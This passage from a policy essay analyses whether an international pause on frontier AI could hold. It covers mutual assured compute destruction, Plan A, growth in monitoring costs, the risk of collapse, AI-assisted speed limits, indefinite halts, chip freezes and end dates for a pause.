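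As a government's own compute and factories become more valuable, it needs to think disaster more likely before carrying out the threat makes sense. Suppose it would lose 100 if its rival's breakout ended in disaster and nothing if the breakout proved harmless. Carrying out the threat would certainly prevent the breakout, but the government would lose its own compute and factories. If those are worth 5, it should act whenever it thinks disaster is more than 5% likely, but if they have grown to be worth 60, the threshold rises to 60%.

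A bigger stock of chips also makes a breakout faster and probably more dangerous, which gives a government more reason to carry out its threat. But the chance of disaster cannot rise above 100%, and a government that thinks AI is controllable may not raise its estimate much. Whether it would act depends heavily on what it fears. If it counts human extinction as a loss of 1,000, it should give up an economy worth 60 to avoid a 6% risk. Davidson therefore thinks MACD is stable only while both governments are convinced that a fast intelligence explosion carries an unacceptable risk of AI takeover. New presidents may not be convinced, and a few days of hesitation could give the defector enough time to succeed.

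A government that mainly fears losing the race has less reason to carry out the threat, particularly in China. In 2040 under Plan A, China would have 57% as much compute as the United States. If both sides destroyed everything outside their reserves, it would have 10% as much. China would therefore lose most of its relative strength by punishing an American breakout, while the United States would gain relative strength by punishing a Chinese one. This makes the American threat more credible, so the deal would restrain China more than the United States.

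The attacks on Iran in June 2025 show that governments will sometimes destroy a rival's facilities to stop a breakout, but Israel and the United States did not have to give up their own nuclear programmes to do it. Gan's leader faces a choice closer to the one in Plan A, because it has to prefer a dangerous race to letting a cheater win. However, even a race would not require it to wreck its own economy first.

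### The AI Futures Project's answer

Kokotajlo agrees that the consequences of destroying compute would be severe, and says that they should be. If they were minor, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. But if governments were never willing to do it, a country could build something terrifying without being stopped. He wants the consequences to be severe enough that a government would accept them only to prevent something worse, and expects ordinary diplomacy to deal with everything else.

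In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring skills while people are using it. American regulators are alarmed because they judge models safe by testing them before release, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

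The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that this leaves out half of an agreement, because two countries that can cripple each other's economies would want to know beforehand how they would settle disputes, and Plan A offers only bargaining. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better proposal, but still considered transparency plus MACD much better than having neither.

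1a3orn also points out that no instrument can detect the start of an intelligence explosion, whereas radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. Governments would instead depend on experts, who often disagree. Governments might also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy came to rely less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips, and American leaders would have to consider this before signing. Each side would also worry about the other having an unstable leader.

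Kokotajlo concedes that a government might defect, betting that the others won't carry out their threats. In his example, a new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not convinced but think things will probably turn out fine, so they might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres". He considers even this better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and the remaining risk would have looked modest.

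That comparison is fair if the extra years of safety research are worth more than the slower explosion the world would have had without the deal. But it does not make the threat better at holding a pause together. The government most likely to break a halt is one that is confident in its own safety work, and Kokotajlo expects the others to hesitate in that case. A more careful defector could also advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify wrecking the world economy.

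### Making the threat easier to carry out

Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the overhang grows. They would bomb the data centres whenever they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. A defector could no longer count on its rival hesitating, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year adds up to a nearly 10% chance of at least one over ten years. The pause exists because governments do not yet trust AI systems, but this plan would require governments to trust them with most of the economy.

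Governments could also make the punishment less destructive. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that fall back on a basic set of rules when their permission expires. Under these rules, the chips could keep running approved models for customers but could not do AI research. If Plan A's chips worked like this, a government could stop its rival's research, and lose its own in return, while hospitals and businesses on both sides kept their services. The threat would be far more believable because carrying it out would do much less harm.

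According to the study, such a fallback would probably be very difficult to build in early versions. The chip would have to distinguish a model helping a customer write software from one helping to design its successor. A defector would disguise the design work as customer work, and any mistake in the rules would leave the defector with a large supply of working chips.

Governments could also limit the stock of compute they might later have to destroy. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A that restricted compute more than algorithms would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo calls it a very reasonable alternative but still prefers to let compute grow, because new algorithms are hard to take back and safer methods may need much more compute. If models that reason in readable text needed ten times as much, a country that was still adding chips could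 cover the difference within a year or two.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going much further and dismantling the chip industry at the start of the halt. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so there would be no immediate race if the agreement collapsed. One of the plan's authors replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if no legal project was ahead of it.

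Dismantling the industry would also cause an enormous immediate financial loss, and might be impossible to negotiate. But governments would accept that loss when they signed, when political support for the halt would presumably be near its peak. Under MACD, leaders who had never agreed to it would have to accept a larger loss years later, and perhaps with only days to act.

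## How long a pause should last if its stability declines

The gain from breaking a pause may grow every year, but governments may still have no reason to defect if keeping the pause also becomes more valuable. Premise 5 of the stability argument is that S, the value of staying in, does not rise enough to offset the growing gain. In the first section's example, the other parties needed a 72% chance of stopping a breakout worth 20 when S was 2, but only 32% when S was 12. How long a pause can safely last therefore depends partly on what raises or lowers S.

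### What could make a halt steadier

Monitoring should get better with practice, though much of the equipment does not exist yet. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for monitoring data centres is one to two years away. But *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, an essay critical of the plan, cites the AI Futures Project's own assessment that core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is off track. The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to an inventory of about 99% of the world's AI compute in roughly three years.

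Gan's model gives an idea of how quickly monitoring would have to get cheaper. In the main example, governments stop paying for it after 18.9 months because catch-up times have become too short. By the simpler formula, the agreement could continue to month 24 if the cost of each finding had fallen by about 20% by then, to month 36 if it had halved, and to month 60 if it had fallen by 85%. After that, the cost would have to keep halving every year for as long as chip stocks doubled every six months. A 20% fall is plausible, since the first inspections would probably be clumsy, but it is hard to believe that the cost would halve every year for a decade. If chip stocks stopped growing, catch-up times would stop shrinking too, and any fall in cost would make the agreement easier to keep.

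Inspectors also accumulate records as a pause continues. They could use chipmakers' customer records to trace hardware outside the giant data centres, then compare later inventories with earlier ones. This helps most against slow projects. If inspectors have a 2% chance of finding a covert project each month, they have a 70% chance of finding it within five years and a 91% chance within ten. But a project that needs only six months has an 89% chance of finishing before they find it, and better training methods gradually shorten the time a project needs.

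Repeated renewal can raise S because a country that expects many more years of cooperation has more to lose by cheating. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35% to 40% chance that such a deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. The critical essay reports that the plan's authors estimate the chance at about 48% over ten years. If both figures describe the same deal, the annual risk falls from about 9% in the first five years to about 3% or 4% in the next five.

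That would mean a deal becomes more stable with age, the opposite of what the stability argument implies. The author who gave the five-year estimate expects better AI to help develop technologies that stabilise the deal. But the falling risk could also be a selection effect. If some deals are fragile from the start and collapse early, the surviving deals will be more stable on average, even if each is slowly weakening.

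Safety research can also raise S, provided it helps countries that keep the pause more than those that break it. Governments would also be more willing to wait if they could see progress towards a safe restart.

### What wears a halt down

New leaders may not value an agreement that their predecessors signed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews how countries have left comparable treaties. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, rejoining in between. A ten-year AI pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. Better monitoring would not solve this problem because, as the critical essay argues, showing whether a country is meeting its obligations does not give it a reason to keep accepting them as its leaders and relative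 power change.

A successful pause also prevents the accidents that would remind voters why it exists, and Davidson worries that public support would fade.

Meanwhile, the forgone benefits add up. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. If a government thinks a pause lowers growth by three percentage points a year, it would expect that without the pause its economy would be about 16% larger after five years and 34% larger after ten.

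New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a recent example of an agreement that politics weakened over time. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of non-compliance, though it said it would still respect the limits on weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026.

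Alexander regards the suspension of New START as the clearest precedent for the decay of an AI deal, but it supports only part of the stability argument. The United States and Russia had spare warheads throughout that they could have loaded onto existing missiles, and there is little sign that this capacity caused the suspension. The value they placed on cooperation had fallen. Together with its predecessor, START, the treaty had lasted roughly three decades under American presidents of both parties. An AI pause of that length would face similar political changes while breakout times were also getting shorter.

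### Waiting for weeks or months

One response is to end each pause before much unused training capacity builds up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and proposes speed limits instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

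Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

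This approach is compatible with the claim that a defector could quickly turn unused potential into a valuable lead. It is meant to make premise 1 false, or nearly so. If compute grows 2.6x a year and efficiency 3x, potential training grows by 8% in 14 days and 66% in 90 days, compared with 61-fold in two years. Even these figures overstate the build-up, because companies could keep using older models for research during the wait.

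A company could still be tempted to skip the wait, because it would gain up to 90 days of research with a better model than its rivals were using. If that model made research ten times as fast as today, 90 days would produce about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Inspectors who took three months to confirm a violation would be too late to stop it. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, which should help confirm violations sooner. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, so he also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China.

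In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Anthropic's models after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 90 days to nearly 18 months. Even with 90-day waits, researchers would have only three months to study each model before it began helping to build its successor. Short waits avoid most of the instability, but they also provide little of the time that a pause is meant to give.

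*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, so that the world has the option to gain time. It does not say how long a pause should last. The proposal addresses premise 4, that detection and response will not speed up enough. If governments prepared the tools in advance, they would not have to use the safest months of a pause to build them. In Gan's main example, an agreement that needed a year to get its monitoring working would have only about seven months left. But preparing first also means that AI will be more capable when the pause begins, which could shorten the starting breakout time.

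### Finishing within a decade or two

Plan A assumes that unused training capacity will grow and that the deal may weaken, so it is designed to finish before the deal collapses. The table shows how likely a deal is to survive for various periods if its annual risk of collapse stays constant. The highest risk shown is close to the estimate for Plan A's first five years.

| Annual risk of collapse | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
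|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 1% |

At 9% a year, a plan that produced nothing useful until its tenth year would probably fail. Plan A is meant to produce benefits along the way. One of its authors argues that if the deal dissolved after three years, developers would have used improved AI for a lot of safety research, whereas a complete halt would mainly have given them more time.

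The plan is also meant to make premise 5 false by giving people growing benefits from the deal. In the scenario, each American receives an AI-funded dividend of $25,000 a year from 2033. A government that broke the deal would put that income at risk. The estimate that the deal becomes more stable over time seems to depend partly on benefits like these arriving on schedule.

Alexander also argues against waiting too long because a longer delay, though it lowers the danger from AI, leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped prevent. Alexander thinks these risks alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the risk of collapse does, though still decades, not centuries. The delay could also be longer if governments came to trust aligned AIs to prevent coups and nuclear war. In Alexander's view, those AIs could then take until 2100 to make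 sure that superintelligence was safe.

The plan's main weakness is that moving forward takes every country closer to dangerous capabilities. Breakout from the level of top human experts would probably be much faster than from today's level. One commenter also argued that the plan would replace a simple rule against training new AI with continual, difficult judgements about which systems were safe. Governments could disagree about each judgement, and companies would have an incentive to push for more lenient ones.

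### Stopping indefinitely

Plan S, the AI Futures Project's name for shutting down frontier AI development, would avoid many of those judgements. Nate Soares prefers Plan S. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He hopes an attempt at Plan A might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

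Soares rejects premise 3, because he expects whoever builds superintelligence to die along with everyone else. Governments that disagreed with him would still be tempted to break out, so an indefinite halt also has to make premise 1 false by strictly limiting chips and research. Scher and colleagues say the risks might warrant slowing or stopping AI progress for decades, and over such periods even small gaps in the limits matter. In the second section's example of an imperfect full ban, potential training grew 1.8-fold a year, which would compound to about 130,000-fold after 20 years. To keep total growth below a hundredfold, governments would have to limit annual growth to about 20% for a 25-year halt and 10% for a 50-year one.

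Governments would also have to keep the rules up to date. *Article XIV* of a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lets a technical body change specific definitions with a majority vote of its Executive Council, but every member must accept amendments to the main text. Requiring unanimity would protect the treaty from governments that wanted to weaken it, but would also let a single government block a necessary change. A government might leave or cheat if others blocked a change it wanted.

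Supporters of a pause cite human cloning as a technology that the world has largely left alone. The example gives reason to hope that people are willing to forgo a technology, but less reason to hope that rival governments would keep to an AI pause, because no country expects to gain a decisive lead by cloning people.

The Plan A author who gave the five-year estimate thinks that if the risk of collapse were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better. Even then, this author would want Plan S to lead to superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because covert projects and other global dangers would remain.

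### Freezing chips first

In Forethought's critique, Davidson instead proposes banning new chips and factories while letting capability rise slowly through better software. The ban is meant to make premise 1 false for hardware.

In Gan's main example, a follower's catch-up time would stay just under 15 months if compute stopped growing, more than twice the minimum needed for an agreement, so the build-up of chips would no longer limit how long a pause could last. New methods, which the model leaves out, would still shorten the catch-up time. One commenter who favours a similar approach guesses that heavily restricting the compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years.

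Davidson would begin by allowing software progress while freezing chip production. This is partly because that choice is easier to reverse, and nobody yet knows whether it is safer to raise capability through software or through chips. Over time, governments would learn whether they could eliminate covert projects and whether they could destroy a defector's data centres quickly enough. They could then switch to building chips if necessary, although this would take a while.

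This approach has two main drawbacks. Developers would have less compute for large models that reason in readable text, so they would have to learn sooner how to make neuralese safe, and covert projects would gain more from leaked software. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that need a great many chips. Developers could also design legal software and hardware to work together, so that the software ran very inefficiently on a covert project's chips. If these measures failed, better methods could make a small stock of hidden chips dangerous even though the declared stock was not growing.

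For a long pause, freezing chips first still seems better because it slows the growth of the unused training capacity that governments would find hardest to give up later. The case is weaker if inspectors cannot find most hidden chips early on.

### Whether to set an end date

Finke reviewed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none included conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered what should happen if a member wanted to leave early. An AI pause also needs conditions for ending, because most of its supporters want development to resume at some point.

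Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree on conditions by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred, such as a country outside the agreement catching up.

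Finke's proposal is modeled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the ozone layer before deciding what to restrict. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol, and no country that ratified either agreement has withdrawn. Finke would impose limits on AI immediately and leave only the exit conditions to be decided later.

Those conditions would be hard to write. Companies that wanted to resume training would look for ways to meet them on paper, while opponents might try to keep them from being met. Finke cites a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing the first test had been the condition for resuming training, the world would have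 lifted its limits too early.

Under Finke's proposal, potential would still build up. The proposal is meant to make premise 5 false by giving governments a say in how the pause ends and a lawful way out, so they have less reason to cheat. But a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, block the extension and wait for the pause to expire. By then the overhang could be very large. At current growth rates, the chip stock alone would grow about 120-fold in five years, so a pause of that length would probably need limits on chips as well.

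A known end date can both strengthen and weaken the incentive to wait. It discourages cheating near the end, because a country that breaks the pause a month early gains only a month's head start. In Gan's model, a secret programme has no chance of success if the others are due to restart before it catches up. A short enough pause could therefore hold throughout. In the main example, the agreement fails at month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.9 months. If everyone knew that training would resume by about month 26, a programme launched after month 18.9 would be too late, so the pause could hold until then.

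But Finke points out that developers who are confident a pause will expire can use the remaining time to prepare. They could buy chips, hire researchers and plan large training runs without breaking any rule, which would also shorten breakout times. If breakout took only three weeks, a known end date would remove the temptation to cheat only for about the last three weeks. An end date therefore makes a short pause easier to keep, but it helps much less with a long one unless the agreement also restricts preparations.

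Governments could avoid a single restart date by raising the training limit in stages, as Finke envisages. Each stage would use up some of the unused training capacity and give developers less reason to prepare for one large race. Governments could also stop between stages if a new model behaved badly, though they would first have to agree that it had.
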